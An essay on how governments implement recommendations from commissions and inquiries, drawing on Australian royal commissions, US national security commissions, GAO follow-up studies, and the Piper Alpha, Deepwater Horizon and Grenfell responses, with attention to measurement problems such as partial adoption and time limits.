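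The building industry commission made 212 numbered recommendations. The government answered 142 of them by saying its response was "reflected in the BCIIB", the Building and Construction Industry Improvement Bill. Stark and colleagues found that only 43 of the 142 made it into the revised law. They read "reflected in the BCIIB" as a claim that the government was broadly following the spirit of the commission. The government labelled another 18 recommendations "under consideration" and never implemented them. Former officials told the researchers that public servants had little enthusiasm for the commission's recommendations.

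Part of that shortfall arose in Parliament. The Australian Democrats, a small party that often held the deciding votes in the Senate, calculated that the 2003 bill would implement 120 of the 212 recommendations. They still opposed it outright, explaining in the Australian Senate's *Democrat Minority Report* that they thought the industry needed better enforcement of existing law rather than a special law of its own. The bill passed the lower house but lapsed before the Senate had finished with it. Ministers had said the bill covered 142 recommendations, the Democrats counted 120, and 43 became law. A researcher who has only the first and last of these figures could blame rewriting by ministers for losses that occurred in Parliament.

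### Offloading

Offloading means accepting a recommendation, passing it to another body and taking no further action. By Stark and colleagues' count, the government passed 29 of the 61 HIH recommendations to regulators, private or independent organisations, or the states. The boundary of the category is slightly unclear. In its September 2003 response, the government used the words "will refer" for 31 whole recommendations and part of another, and it promised to write to or consult outside bodies about several more.

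A government often has to pass recommendations to other bodies. Australia's federal government cannot abolish a state tax, and few people would want ministers to write the stock exchange's rules. Whether these recommendations are enacted then depends on who receives them. According to Stark and colleagues, APRA implemented most of those it received, while the states, the stock exchange and the accounting standards bodies neglected theirs. APRA had the legal powers, new money and a reputation to repair after a recent disaster. The states had a reason to refuse, since the commissioner wanted them to give up revenue. By May 2004 most of them had declined to abolish stamp duty on insurance, or even to stop charging it on the part of a premium that was already federal tax.

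Stark and colleagues criticise governments for calling such recommendations implemented without checking. There was some checking in the HIH case, where the Treasurer asked each body to report back and the Treasury published the replies eight months later. Those replies also suggest that "neglected" is too simple a label for the stock exchange's response. The commissioner had wanted the exchange's listing rules to forbid companies from shutting critical analysts out of briefings. The exchange instead added a discussion of the problem to a guidance note, which would be dilution because it substituted guidance for the proposed rule.

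When a government passes responsibility for a recommendation to other bodies, researchers should trace what each body did with it. If a government refers a recommended battery test to eight regional fire authorities and two adopt it, the researcher should report that two of the eight adopted it, because neither "implemented" nor "dropped" would be accurate.

### Partial adoption and official counts

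In the Australian study, the overall rate changes by eight percentage points depending on whether partial adoptions count as adopted. The effect can be much larger. In 2018 the consultancy Deloitte examined 339 recommendations from the 1991 report of a royal commission on Aboriginal deaths in custody. The National Indigenous Australians Agency's *Review of the implementation of the recommendations of the Royal Commission* lists 64 per cent as complete, 14 per cent as mostly complete, 16 per cent as partially complete and 6 per cent as not implemented. Governments could therefore truthfully be said to have completed 64 per cent of the recommendations or to have acted on 94 per cent, depending on whether the mostly and partially complete ones are counted.

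Partial adoption also covers very different losses. Deloitte classes as partially complete a recommendation for a new programme employing Aboriginal staff, where the government set up the programme but did not hire the staff. If the staffing was the main requirement, the government missed it. A single "partial" label would not distinguish that case from a programme that opened six months late. It is better to record what was lost, and to publish the adoption rate with and without the diluted recommendations.

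Official counts need particularly careful checking. Before the HIH commission reported, the government already planned to make the two most senior partners on a company's audit rotate off it after five years. Recommendation 12 would have extended this rule to other senior members of the audit team. In September 2003 the government declined, saying that the extension would not make auditors more independent. But its table of May 2004 said that a new company law bill "will implement this recommendation" by making the two senior partners rotate. Readers could not tell from the table alone that this was the rule the commissioner had wanted to extend. The bill also imposed a two-year gap before anyone with a significant role in an audit could return to the same client, so a generous coder might choose "diluted".

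Hiring a consultant only partly solves the problem. Deloitte searched public documents, then asked governments what else they had done. Anthony, Jordan and colleagues (2021) dispute the result in *30 Years On*, arguing that governments had breached many recommendations that Deloitte counted as implemented. One of these was for urgent action to reduce the rate at which Aboriginal children entered the criminal justice system. Deloitte rated it as fully or almost fully implemented, yet Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children were still 17 times more likely than other children to be locked up. A list of government actions cannot establish that a recommended result was achieved.

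Ministers nevertheless used the review as a defence. In 2020 the minister for Indigenous Australians cited it to say that the federal government had fully or mostly implemented 91 per cent of the recommendations it was responsible for. That figure leaves out the 116 recommendations that only the states and territories were responsible for, including many on policing and prisons.

### Verdicts change with the date

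The last of the HIH commission's 61 recommendations was a permanent scheme to protect policyholders when an insurer fails. The government commissioned a study, which concluded in March 2004 that the costs and benefits were finely balanced. In 2005 a council of financial regulators recommended that the government consider such a scheme. There was still no law in 2007, and a researcher could reasonably have classified the recommendation as dropped. The Australian Treasury's *Aftermath of the HIH collapse* records that Parliament passed one in 2008, at the height of the global financial crisis. The recommendation could then fairly be classified as enacted, though the commission probably deserves only part of the credit, since the regulators had revived the idea and the crisis made it urgent.

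Enacted recommendations can also be undone later. In February 2005, after the building industry bill had lapsed, the government told a committee that it would reintroduce the bill but had not settled its form (Australian Senate, *Questions on Notice*, 2005). A revised version became law that year and created a new regulator. That regulator was later abolished, and in 2013 another government introduced a bill to re-establish it (Australian Government, explanatory notes to the *Building and Construction Industry (Improving Productivity) Bill 2013*). Stark and colleagues heard repeatedly that changes of government and party leader between 2007 and 2019 had killed reforms, especially those concerning unions. Every verdict should therefore carry a date, and a later repeal should get its own entry.

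A recent recommendation that the government has not yet acted on should count as undecided. Counting it as dropped would distort the comparison between safety and promotion recommendations. Suppose a commission recommends ten grants and ten binding rules, and the government eventually adopts six of each. The grants can be enacted in a single budget, but the rules take four years. A researcher who checks after two years and treats everything pending as dropped will report an adoption rate of 60 per cent for the grants and zero for the rules. Since safety advice more often needs binding rules, this mistake would look like a bias against safety. The risk of this mistake is serious for AI, because several of the main commissions reported only in 2024 or 2025.

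Giving a range is the honest way to report undecided cases. If a government has put six of 20 safety recommendations into operation, dropped four and left ten undecided, the eventual implementation rate could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent. Leaving out the undecided cases gives 60 per cent, but that assumes they will turn out like the others, which they may not, because governments tend to implement easy measures first.

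There must be a limit on how long a recommendation can be scored "undecided", or a government could avoid a bad score by never finishing. The HIH commissioner also recommended that APRA supervise mutual funds that offer cover resembling insurance. In 2007 the government decided that it lacked the data to justify this, required the funds to supply some, and promised a review within three years. It then extended the data collection three times. More than a decade after the recommendation, the Treasury had made no further progress.

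Five years is a sensible limit for most recommendations, though large reforms may need longer. It was the shortest gap that Stark and colleagues allowed, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also tracks how many of its recommendations agencies have implemented after five years. The figure was 77 per cent in January 2026 (Legis1, 2026). The office uses a separate category, "Closed – not implemented", to distinguish recommendations that are closed without action from those that are merely slow (GAO, 2025). The researcher should fix the limit before looking at the results and use the same one for safety and promotion. If the government acts after the limit, the recommendation counts as revived.

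### Implementation and effect

A recommendation can be implemented and still change very little. The Oil-for-Food inquiry made only five recommendations, and all were implemented. Two of them led to new Acts in 2007, but Stark and colleagues found that neither Act had brought about significant reform. The building and trade union commissions each had 38 per cent of their recommendations implemented. Interviewees agreed that the building commission had significant effects, chiefly through a new regulator and changes to the industry's code of practice. None said the same of the trade union commission, although it also led to a new regulator, for unions and employer associations.

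One large measure can outweigh a hundred technical ones, so Stark and colleagues added interviews to their count. They had only 48 interviews for six inquiries, about eight for each, and people who have spent years fighting over a policy are not neutral judges of its effects. Figures on deaths, injuries or failures help when they exist, but they may have changed for reasons other than the recommendation.

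The deaths in custody commission's central finding was that Aboriginal people in custody did not die at a higher rate than other prisoners, but were far more likely to be in custody. According to Deloitte, governments had since fully implemented an above-average share of the recommendations on prison safety and a below-average share of those on alternatives to custody. In the 27 years after the commission's report, the death rate of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in custody halved, while their share of the prison population doubled. Anthony and colleagues estimate that the number of deaths rose from about ten a year in the period the commission studied to about 16 a year afterwards. Prisons had probably become safer, but more Aboriginal people died in them because many more were imprisoned.

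## Which commissions and recommendations have succeeded

Six Australian inquiries are too few to show why some commissions get far more of their advice adopted than others. Political scientists have studied larger groups, mostly in the United States. They disagree about how often commissions succeed, in large part because they counted different things.

### Crises, sponsors and mandates

*The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011) examined all 51 American commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. Tama expected a commission to have more influence if it followed a crisis, if the executive branch rather than Congress set it up, or if it had a narrow mandate.

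To measure influence, Tama checked whether the government had adopted each commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's work with his reply. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

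Crises made the clearest difference. Tama calls a panel a crisis commission if the government created it in response to a disaster or scandal, and an agenda commission if the government created it to advance a policy when there was no crisis. Tama and Kirchhoff (2019), in *What Makes Commissions Successful*, give adoption rates for a later version of the data, with 55 commissions:

| Main recommendations | Crisis commissions | Agenda commissions |
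|---|---|---|
| Fully adopted | 56% | 31% |
| Partly adopted | 15% | 17% |
| Not adopted | 29% | 52% |

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama reports that the statistical tests also supported the other two expectations. Executive commissions did better than congressional ones, which he attributes to their speed and less partisan membership. Congress can take so long to create a panel and appoint its members that the pressure for reform has faded by the time they report. Narrow mandates helped because members found it easier to agree and to campaign for their proposals.

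The 9/11 Commission is a big exception. Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate, yet no commission had a higher rating. Tama credits the scale of the attack, the members' unity and their persistent lobbying. A crisis doesn't help a commission that reports too late, however. Nick Tonckens and Heather Szilagyi describe one such case, the inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, in their comparison of six congressional commissions for the legal website Just Security. Congress passed its main financial reform law in 2010, but the inquiry didn't report until 2011, and all four Republican-appointed members dissented.

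Governments fully adopted more than half of the main proposals from commissions that followed a crisis. Many of these were probably safety recommendations, since a commission that follows a bombing or an intelligence failure is mostly trying to prevent another one. This seems encouraging for safety advice, but the proposals mainly required the government to change itself, by guarding embassies better or merging agencies, and no industry had to pay. In a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama also argues that commissions can help presidents assert power over agencies, because the reforms often centralise policy making, and tests this on the extended data. Requiring a yearly fire test at battery sites would not give a president that benefit.

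Tama's two measures sometimes give different results. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, points out that the government adopted none of the main recommendations of a 2000 commission on terrorism in the next year and a half, yet interviewees gave it a score of 3.08. They gave 2.78 to the Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, where Johnson had worked and which he credits with many quiet improvements. Tama had between two and 20 interviews per commission, with a median of six, so one or two generous former members could shift a score. Tama replies that officials know about changes that outsiders cannot see.

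The two-year limit also affects which commissions count as successes. The Hart-Rudman Commission proposed a homeland security agency in January 2001, and Congress created the department 22 months later, just inside the limit. Tama treats Hart-Rudman as an agenda commission, so the figures for agenda commissions probably include a success that depended on a crisis. President George W. Bush rejected the Iraq Study Group's main proposals in 2006. Barack Obama later based his plan for ending the war on them and began carrying it out as president in 2009, just after the limit had passed.

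Some recommendations that count as adopted were seriously weakened. The 9/11 Commission wanted a powerful director of national intelligence. Congress created the post but, after the Department of Defense complained, withheld much of the authority over budgets and staff.

### The sceptics

The political scientist Amy Zegart reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Spying Blind*, her 2007 book on why American intelligence agencies failed to adapt before the attacks of 11 September 2001. She traced 340 recommendations on intelligence from twelve studies published in the decade before the attacks. The government fully implemented 35 (10 per cent), partly implemented 30 (9 per cent) and took no action on 268 (79 per cent). Zegart could not establish how far the other seven had been implemented.

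Even the 35 successes were not very impressive. Zegart notes in the book that they included several minor proposals to keep studying a problem. In *9/11*, a blog post defending the book, Zegart (2007) says that most of them were such proposals.

Her results differ from Tama's partly because they counted differently. He followed only each commission's main recommendations and asked whether the government had adopted them, while she counted every recommendation on intelligence and asked whether the government had implemented it. Only six of the twelve studies she examined came from commissions, and those six produced 97 of the 340 recommendations. The rest came from think tanks, congressional staff, a White House review and the FBI's own strategic plan, so the 79 per cent is not a failure rate for commissions alone.

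Lack of time is a weaker objection. Three of the commissions reported in 2000 or 2001, leaving the government less than two years to act before the attacks, but they made only 28 of the intelligence recommendations. Even if the government had acted on none of the 28, excluding them would lower the share with no action to 77 per cent.

Tama's own explanation is that Zegart studied a decade without a major intelligence crisis. That fits his finding that governments did not even partly adopt about half of the main recommendations of agenda commissions. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* questions whether the inaction was a mistake. It disputes Zegart's assumption that the agencies needed reorganising, and argues that they had given accurate strategic warning of the terrorist threat.

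Governments often appoint commissions to delay a decision or deflect blame, as critics have long complained. Monash Lens' *How royal commissions can have more influence and deliver value outcomes* (2020) lists assuring the public that the government takes an issue seriously as one of the reasons for Australian royal commissions. Tama accepts that Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission in 2004 mainly to defuse anger over the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

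Yet that commission changed a good deal. It made 74 proposals, and a White House adviser, Frances Townsend, pressed reluctant agency heads to act on them. Within a year the FBI had created a national security branch, although the bureau's director had opposed the proposal for it. Officials told Tama that this would not have happened without the report. In his data, commissions that governments appoint to relieve pressure tend to produce more reform than those they appoint to change policy, probably because the same pressure makes it harder for a president to reject their proposals.

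Tama thinks commissions influence policy through political credibility more than expertise, because politicians and voters take a unanimous report from respected members of both parties as a sign that a proposal is sound. *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) casts some doubt on this. Its four survey experiments challenge the idea that the public sees commissions as more credible or effective, and suggest that a president can use one to look active without a backlash for inaction. Commissions could still influence legislators, since the experiments surveyed only the public.

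It is also hard to know how much credit a commission deserves for a reform it recommended. Dahl (2020), in *Too Soon for a Coronavirus Commission*, lists other pressures that helped the 9/11 Commission's intelligence reforms through Congress. The head of the CIA had resigned, the intelligence failures over Iraq had become public, and the victims' families were lobbying hard. Many of the ideas were also old, with proposals for a national intelligence director going back at least to 1971.

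Thomas Wolanin made the first systematic count of responses to commissions, in 1975. According to Tama, Wolanin traced 99 commissions and found that the executive or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. This seems closer to Tama's results than to Zegart's, but it could be consistent with a success rate per recommendation about as low as Zegart's, because each commission needed only one important recommendation to be acted on. If a commission makes five important recommendations, and each has an independent 13 per cent chance of adoption, the chance that the government adopts at least one is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50 per cent.

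### Regulative and distributive advice

Unlike these counts, Terrence Tutchings's 1979 study of American presidential commissions separated recommendations by the kind of action they require. It classed them as regulative, which roughly means imposing binding duties, or distributive, which roughly means providing money. Both categories also appear in Lowi's work.

Tutchings drew on a theory by the political scientists Robert Salisbury and John Heinz that the type of policy a government produces depends on the pattern of demand for it and how hard it is to reach a decision. He found that the theory did not explain what commissions recommended, since the type of recommendation had little association with either demand or how hard it was to obtain information. Commissions were also surprisingly ambitious, given the usual expectation that policy will change little, if at all. He thought the theory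 applied better to how presidents and Congress responded.

If he was right, commissioners may propose regulation without much regard for who wants it, while politicians take more notice of demand. Regulative advice with well-organised opponents would then tend to fail after publication. This would fit the instrument explanation, but it is inferred from a general pattern, and Tutchings's study does not establish whether governments treat regulative advice worse than distributive advice.

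Tutchings scored each commission's recommendations together on an overall index, then sorted the sets into two groups, counting a set as regulative if most of its recommendations were. If a mostly regulative commission also proposed a grant, the grant was counted in the regulative group, so the comparison cannot show whether the government welcomed the grant and ignored the rules. The two groups of commissions may also have differed in timing or sponsor, which Tama found to matter.

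The categories also leave out purpose, so even a large gap between regulative and distributive advice would not show whether politicians disliked safety.

### What helps a recommendation

The best evidence on individual recommendations is old and comes from case studies. For GAO's *Better Followup System Needed To Deal With Recommendations By Study Commissions*, Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, followed up five commissions in the mid-1970s:

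| Commission | Reported | Recommendations | What the executive branch did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban problems | December 1968 | 150 | Put no office in charge, and could name no action that resulted directly |
| Public land law | June 1970 | 137 | Two departments responded separately, with no common position |
| Government procurement | December 1972 | 149 | Gave recommendations to lead agencies and tracked all of them |
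| Water | June 1973 | 232 | Gave Congress some general comments, but not the formal response the law called for |
| Materials policy | June 1973 | 177, plus 12 summary ones | Replied in writing, without a plan for carrying them out |

**Specificity** probably helps, but most of the evidence is testimony from officials, who have an obvious reason to blame the wording when they have done little. Officials told GAO that the materials commission's advice was too general to turn into plans, and the White House budget office said that a lack of precision had often counted against commissions. But the materials commission's groundwater proposal was fairly concrete. It asked the government to finish surveying the country's major aquifers early and to monitor those under heavy use. The government's reply was vaguer, agreeing in principle and saying that two departments "are working toward these ends".

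The highly successful Australian horse flu inquiry also made specific recommendations, but they were modest, so specificity may not explain its success. Precise wording could even lower a commission's score, because ministers can more easily claim to have carried out a vague recommendation.

Two cases suggest that a recommendation's success depends more on who pays than on how much the government spends, as Wilson's scheme would predict. The water commission wanted those who benefited from federal water projects to pay for them, and wanted to end subsidised irrigation. Both measures would have saved public money, but members of the relevant congressional committees and the main water agencies disliked them, and very little happened. By contrast, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998, a commission helped to bring about a sharp increase in spending on embassy security.

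Tama makes a related argument about the 2010 commission on the federal debt, which proposed spending cuts and tax rises that would have affected Americans' standard of living. But he also blames its failure on the lack of a crisis and on disagreement within the commission, where only 11 of the 18 members approved the report. One case cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

Opponents have more chances to stop a recommendation that needs a statute. After the public land commission reported, the Senate passed a land-use planning bill in 1972 and again in 1973. In 1974 it passed a bill to give the Bureau of Land Management a new governing law. The House passed none of them. Congress enacted the bureau's law in October 1976, more than six years after the report. A researcher who allowed five years for adoption would have classed the recommendation as dropped in June 1975.

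Recommendations that need a statute can be much easier to enact as part of a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Tama wrote in Good Authority in 2021 that the latest annual defence bill had enacted 25 recommendations from a cybersecurity commission. Neither GAO nor Tama compares success rates for recommendations that need a statute with those for recommendations that do not, so it is unknown how much needing a statute lowers the chance of success.

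The **number of bodies that must act** seems to matter mainly when nobody coordinates them. The water commission addressed its advice to Congress, federal agencies, states and local bodies. Work on one issue it raised, how to divide water rights between the federal government and the states, stalled largely because state representatives objected to a draft law. But GAO expected the government to accept most of the procurement commission's recommendations, even though they went to 14 lead agencies and 74 task groups. The results may differ because a president can give orders to federal agencies, while states can refuse.

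**A named owner**, meaning an agency or official responsible for the recommendation, has somewhat better support as a factor in success. The public land commission did not clearly say who should act on each recommendation. The housing department put nobody in charge of the urban commission's report, partly because the two disagreed about the commission's remit. The procurement recommendations all had owners. Townsend's work on the Robb-Silberman proposals fits the same pattern. However, governments may be more willing to assign an owner to advice they already intend to follow, which could explain some of the apparent effect.

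A champion, as distinct from an owner, is a powerful politician who wants the proposal to succeed. Tama says that commissions need one, and that the champion may appear only after the report, as Joseph Lieberman did for the homeland security proposal. This is plausible, but Tama's evidence comes from case studies, and a researcher who starts from successful reforms will nearly always find somebody who championed them.

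Tama's data provide no clear evidence that making fewer recommendations helps a commission, though commissioners often hear this advice. He thinks it matters more whether they highlight a few proposals in the summary and in public, since journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful. Glenn Hastedt, another reviewer of his book, suggests as a hypothesis for others to test that reorganisations are harder to implement than changes to budgets or staff. If so, the type of change proposed would matter even within government.

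### Whether follow-up works

GAO attributed the poor results mainly to the lack of a system for following up reports, and regarded the procurement commission as the model. Each task group had to propose accepting, modifying or rejecting a recommendation and give its reasons. Other agencies commented, and the budget office decided the most important and controversial cases. At the request of a House committee, GAO published five progress reports by mid-1975. Subcommittees in both chambers introduced bills. GAO expected the government to reject only 10 to 15 per cent of the recommendations, though two and a half years after the report much of the work of carrying them out remained.

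No statute required any of this, and the results were worse where statutes did require a response. The law creating the water commission required a federal council to send the president and Congress its views on the commission's final report, but GAO found no sign that it had. A 1972 law gives the president a year to tell Congress what he will do about the public recommendations of any presidential advisory committee, or why he will do nothing. The reply to the materials commission took 22 months and, though it otherwise complied with the law, did not say clearly what the government would do or when.

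GAO wanted Congress to strengthen the law by requiring a progress report at least once a year until the government had carried out, as far as it could, the recommendations it had accepted. The budget office objected that this would mean a lot of extra reporting "without identifiable benefit". The Interior Department added that commissions only advise, so nobody should presume that their recommendations have merit. GAO's evidence supported assigning responsibility for recommendations and holding hearings more strongly than it supported another reporting requirement.

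There are also reasons to be careful with the model. The head of GAO had sat on the procurement commission, so GAO was praising a system in which it had monitored advice that its own head had helped to write. The commission also dealt with government purchasing rather than safety. GAO suggested that the follow-up may have worked because none of the bodies running it had a vested interest in the status quo. Bodies following up on a safety rule would often have such an interest, especially if the ministry that enforces the rule also promotes the industry.

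British inquiries usually have no mechanism like the procurement system. The independent monitor of the Australian horse flu recommendations came closer, but most of those recommendations concerned a service the government ran itself, so the monitor did not have to overcome resistance from private firms.

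## What happened to safety recommendations after disasters and abuse inquiries

Tama found that commissions were more successful after a crisis, but those commissions mostly asked governments to reorganise themselves. Inquiries into fires, industrial disasters and child abuse more often recommend changes by landlords, companies and churches.

### 288 recommendations on protecting children

In 2013 Australia appointed a royal commission on child sexual abuse in institutions, which hired the non-profit Parenting Research Centre to find out what had happened to earlier inquiries' recommendations. The centre's *Implementation of recommendations arising from previous inquiries* (2015) covers 288 recommendations from 67 inquiries that reported between 1993 and 2013.

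The commission's senior staff picked recommendations they considered important, and the researchers could not get a fuller explanation of the choice. The commission then used its legal powers to make governments say whether they had carried out each one and supply documents as proof. The researchers compared the documents with each recommendation's wording. If a recommendation called for a change in the law, two people with legal training also checked the statutes. The researchers counted a recommendation as partly implemented if the government had changed it significantly or left it incomplete.

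| Type of recommendation | Number | In full | In part | Not implemented | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 70 | 39% | 21% | 27% | 13% |
| Systems | 62 | 52% | 13% | 21% | 15% |
| Policy | 103 | 50% | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| Practice | 58 | 50% | 14% | 24% | 12% |
| All | 288 | 48% | 16% | 21% | 14% |

(Three recommendations count under more than one type.)

Governments fully implemented a smaller share of the recommendations on legislation than of other types. Most of the gap disappears if partial implementation counts too, with 60 per cent for legislation and 64 to 67 per cent for the other types. That would fit Lowi's evidence that legislators alter binding rules more than they reject them, although with only 70 recommendations on legislation, the gap could be due to chance. The results by subject fit the instrument explanation less well. Recommendations on screening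 people who work with children did best, with 18 of 27 fully implemented, even though screening relies heavily on legal checks. Those on training staff in child protection did worst, with 10 of 17 not implemented, though training seldom needs a statute.

The overall rate of 64 per cent is not directly comparable with the 45 per cent that Stark and colleagues found for six Australian inquiries, so the difference does not show that governments take child protection more seriously. Stark and colleagues followed every recommendation of each inquiry and interviewed outsiders, while the Parenting Research Centre followed a hand-picked selection and relied on governments' own documents. The Centre's classification rules also affect the rate. It first classed recommendations still under consideration as undetermined, then moved them to "not implemented" after the commission commented on a draft.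 Of the 61 recommendations in that category, 24 were in progress or under consideration. Depending on how these, the undetermined cases and the partial ones are counted, the same verdicts give a rate from 48 per cent (139 of 288) to 83 per cent (186 of 223).

The research did not cover whether the measures protected children, and its selection contained no promotion advice for comparison. It is more useful for individual cases. In 2005 a Senate inquiry into children's institutions asked for an outside body to investigate complaints from people dissatisfied with how a church had treated them. Eight years later the government appointed a National Children's Commissioner, who could not handle individual complaints. The same inquiry wanted churches and charities to open their files, and said the government should consider a royal commission if they did not cooperate fully within six months. The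 government appointed one in January 2013, and that commission ordered the research.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry and made 106 recommendations. The government accepted them on 12 November 1990, the day it published them, according to Hansard (1990), the record of debates in the British Parliament. *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations*, a conference paper by officials and engineers, confirms that the government accepted all 106.

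Two of Cullen's recommendations mattered most. The first was to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator. The department also oversaw oil production, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. The second was to require every operator to produce a safety case, a document that identifies what could cause a major accident on an installation and explains how the operator controls those hazards.

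The follow-up was unusually thorough. Hansard (1992) records that the department immediately wrote to companies, asking them to act on whatever did not need legislation. HSE took over and asked for progress reports in July 1991. By January 1992 every operator had replied, and inspectors were checking progress on the platforms and could use enforcement powers if necessary. The safety case became compulsory under regulations made in 1992, and by March 1996 ministers had made four sets of new offshore regulations, according to Hansard (1996). HSE (1995) also published an interim evaluation of the safety case rules, based on five studies, three of them by outside organisations.

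The Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reports that the operators' association had itself proposed both a single regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry, which probably explains why the operators did not fight the recommendations. They had also already begun spending on safety, and the association's director general expected the total since the disaster to reach £750 million by the end of the year.

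Cullen probably succeeded partly by recommending what the industry was willing to accept. A safety case lets each operator choose its own methods, which a detailed rulebook would not, though the regulator still had to be satisfied. But the industry's support may have been as much a result of the disaster, which destroyed a platform and killed 167 people, as a separate cause of reform. Barrell (1992), then head of HSE's offshore division, wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that it often takes a major accident to focus the attention of industry and legislators on weak rules.

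### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. President Barack Obama appointed a commission, which reported in January 2011. Unusually, its seven members then formed a group, Oil Spill Commission Action, that graded progress on their recommendations. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012) reported the first grades, and Efstathiou's *Panel Report Card* reported the second.

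| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| The administration | B | B |
| Industry | C+ | B− |
| Congress | D | D+ |

The commissioners were grading the response to their own advice, so how high the grades were means little, but their order is informative. Federal agencies could act without new legislation, and they increased inspections in the Gulf by 15 per cent, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Congress Gets Low Grade from OSCA* (2013). Companies set up non-profit corporations with equipment to cap a blown-out well, and the commissioners praised them for it (UPI, 2012). The companies needed nobody's permission, and one of them had just lost billions of dollars because it could not stop a leak. The commissioners were less happy with the industry's new safety institute, which they thought was too close to the main trade association.

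Congress did act on part of the report. Taylor (2013), in *Former spill commissioners have 'major concern' with Congress' inaction*, notes that it had taken steps to secure billions of dollars for restoring the Gulf but had not adopted key proposals for preventing another spill. This is close to a direct comparison between measures to fund restoration and measures to prevent spills, since the same legislators were responding to the same disaster. However, the funding was exceptionally easy to pass because the money came largely from fines on the companies responsible and Gulf states had a strong interest in it. Two senators from oil-producing states, Lisa Murkowski and Mary Landrieu, replied in comments carried by Alaska Native News that the industry had already made many safety reforms. They also pointed to a bill, which had been with a Senate committee for eight months, that would write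 the administration's changes into law.

Leaving the changes to agencies was easier than passing a statute, but it let later administrations rewrite them without Congress. In 2016 the Interior Department issued a rule on preventing blowouts, which included a plan for the government to approve the outside firms that verify critical equipment. In 2019, under President Donald Trump, the department removed the approval requirement and loosened others. It tightened parts of the rule again in 2023 under President Joe Biden.

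### Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower in 2017 killed 15 of the building's 37 disabled residents, according to Disability Talk's *Anger as Government Rejects Grenfell Safety Plans* (2022). Firefighters had told people to stay in their flats, the standard advice for British tower blocks, which relies on walls and doors to contain a fire. In October 2019 the inquiry's chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, recommended that the law require the owner and manager of every high-rise residential building to prepare a personal emergency evacuation plan for each resident who might be unable to get out without help. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, promised to implement the inquiry's recommendations in full.

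Inside Housing's *Government rejects Grenfell Inquiry recommendations on evacuation of buildings as 'not proportionate'* reports that experts from the housing and fire industries called the evacuation plans "completely impracticable and not doable" at a private meeting in April 2020. In July the government proposed to require the plans only in buildings with known fire safety problems. The family of Sakina Afrasehabi, a disabled woman who died in the fire, threatened to take the government to court. Ministers held a second consultation in 2021, and in May 2022 they refused to require the plans at all.

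The government cited "practicality, proportionality and safety" in the Home Office's *Emergency Evacuation Information Sharing Plus (EEIS+)* (2022). Most blocks have few or no staff on site. The government expected owners to respond to the duty by keeping staff there day and night, and estimated that even one employee would cost each building between £8,800 and £21,900 a month, which residents would have had to pay. Officials also worried that an evacuation chair on a building's only staircase could slow everyone else down.

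The cost of evacuation plans for disabled residents depends on the staffing assumed. Elspeth Grant, a consultant who prepares the plans, told Inside Housing that the process starts with talking to the resident, finding out whether a partner or neighbour can help, and adding things like handrails or an evacuation chair. The government thought that neighbours might behave differently in a real fire. In *The government's rejection of evacuation plans for disabled residents*, Galea objected that ministers had relied on people with no experience of the plans. Three of the four evacuation experts who gave evidence to the inquiry had favoured moving away from total reliance on staying put.

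Other recommendations from the same report were moving ahead. The UK government's *Progress against the Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 1 recommendations* (2022) lists the refusal alongside new fire safety regulations and the start of the Fire Safety Act 2021. The government was still acting on fire safety, but it rejected a duty that it thought would be expensive every month in thousands of buildings.

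Ministers revived the proposal after a change of government, announcing "Residential PEEPs" in December 2024. They laid regulations before Parliament in July 2025, and these came into force on 6 April 2026. According to the UK Parliament's *Residential Personal Emergency Evacuation Plans (Residential PEEPs)* (2025), disabled residents in England's high-rise blocks, and in some lower ones, are entitled to an assessment of their own risks and a written statement of what to do in a fire. The owner must consider reasonable and proportionate measures, and must tell the fire service about residents who consent.

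Disability Rights UK's *Government Fails to Implement Emergency Evacuation Plans* (2024) called the policy a fire risk assessment with a new name. The regulations came later, and the written statement brings them closer to an evacuation plan. But a resident who cannot use the stairs may receive a statement and still have no one available to carry her down. The recommendation is probably best described as revived but diluted. The duty began six and a half years after the recommendation, so a researcher using a five-year limit would have recorded it as dropped.

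### The National Transportation Safety Board

An inquiry like Grenfell's closes once it has reported, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates transport accidents, has issued recommendations since 1967 and tracks each one until it closes the file. It cannot order anyone to comply, but its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* puts the share implemented at 82 per cent of more than 13,000 closed recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives similar figures of 80.5 per cent for 1988 and 82.2 per cent for 2008.

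This is far above the rates for commissions, partly because much of the advice is small and precise. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, the board asked the manufacturer to revise its maintenance manual. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the manual now includes an instruction to fit a new lock ring each time mechanics take a certain part apart. A commission's main proposals are seldom so easy to carry out. The board also decides for itself whether a response is good enough, and it accepts alternative solutions.

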